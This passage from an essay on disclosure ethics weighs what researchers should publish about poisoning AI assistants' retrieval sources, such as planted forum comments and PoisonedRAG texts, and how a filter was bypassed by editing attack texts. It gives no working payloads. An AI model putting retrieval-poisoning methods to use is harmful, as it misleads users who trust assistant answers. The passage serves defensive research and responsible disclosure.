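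Liu and colleagues argue that their figures help defenders more than manipulators, who can buy or observe the same know-how. Anyone can compile a list of the sites an assistant often cites by asking it questions and counting the citations, so the argument is convincing for such lists. It is less convincing for findings that took thousands of controlled runs, such as which kinds of page influence which models.

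Secrecy also makes defences harder to test. Kumar and Sahaym showed that a filter relied on copied questions by editing PoisonedRAG's original texts. If Zou and colleagues had kept those texts private, the filter's reported accuracy would have been much harder to challenge. Researchers who withhold attack texts from the public should therefore have a way to share them with people who test defences.

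Publication can also reach people whom a private report to AI companies would miss, such as the moderators who changed their practices after the WARP draft appeared. It may put more pressure on companies too. Google clarified its spam policy after Thomas Germain's article, but this is weak evidence because Google may have had other reasons.

### What to include and what to leave out

The public report on the Marlow 2 should name the assistant, the model version and the test dates. It should state what access the researchers assumed the attacker had, and which steps they simulated. Readers also need the number of runs, including failures, and the assistant's answers without the planted comment. If the researchers tested a defence, they should give both its miss rate and its false-positive rate. The report needs only one invented comment to explain how the attack works.

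The report should also record whom the researchers told, when, and how each company replied. Without this, readers can't tell whether a company ignored a warning or never received one. Zhang et al. and Chen et al. may have contacted providers, but their ethics statements don't mention it.

Researchers should leave out the full collection of planted texts and any software that selects pages or posts automatically. They should also omit the addresses of the threads that assistants retrieve most often, forum members' usernames, and the names of real businesses that appear in false claims. If they find a real poisoned comment, they should tell the forum before publishing and avoid linking to the comment.

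Some people still need parts of this material. The provider needs the exact questions, planted texts and logs to reproduce the result. The forum's moderators need the addresses of the vulnerable threads so they can watch them. Researchers who test defences need the planted texts. A university or another independent body could handle their requests, because the original researchers may change jobs or favour people they know.

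Researchers should give the provider a publication date when they send the private report, and that date shouldn't depend on the provider's approval. They can postpone the details of a specific fault if the provider is actively fixing it, and publish the rest on time. In the public version, they should list what they withheld, explain why, and tell other researchers how to request it.
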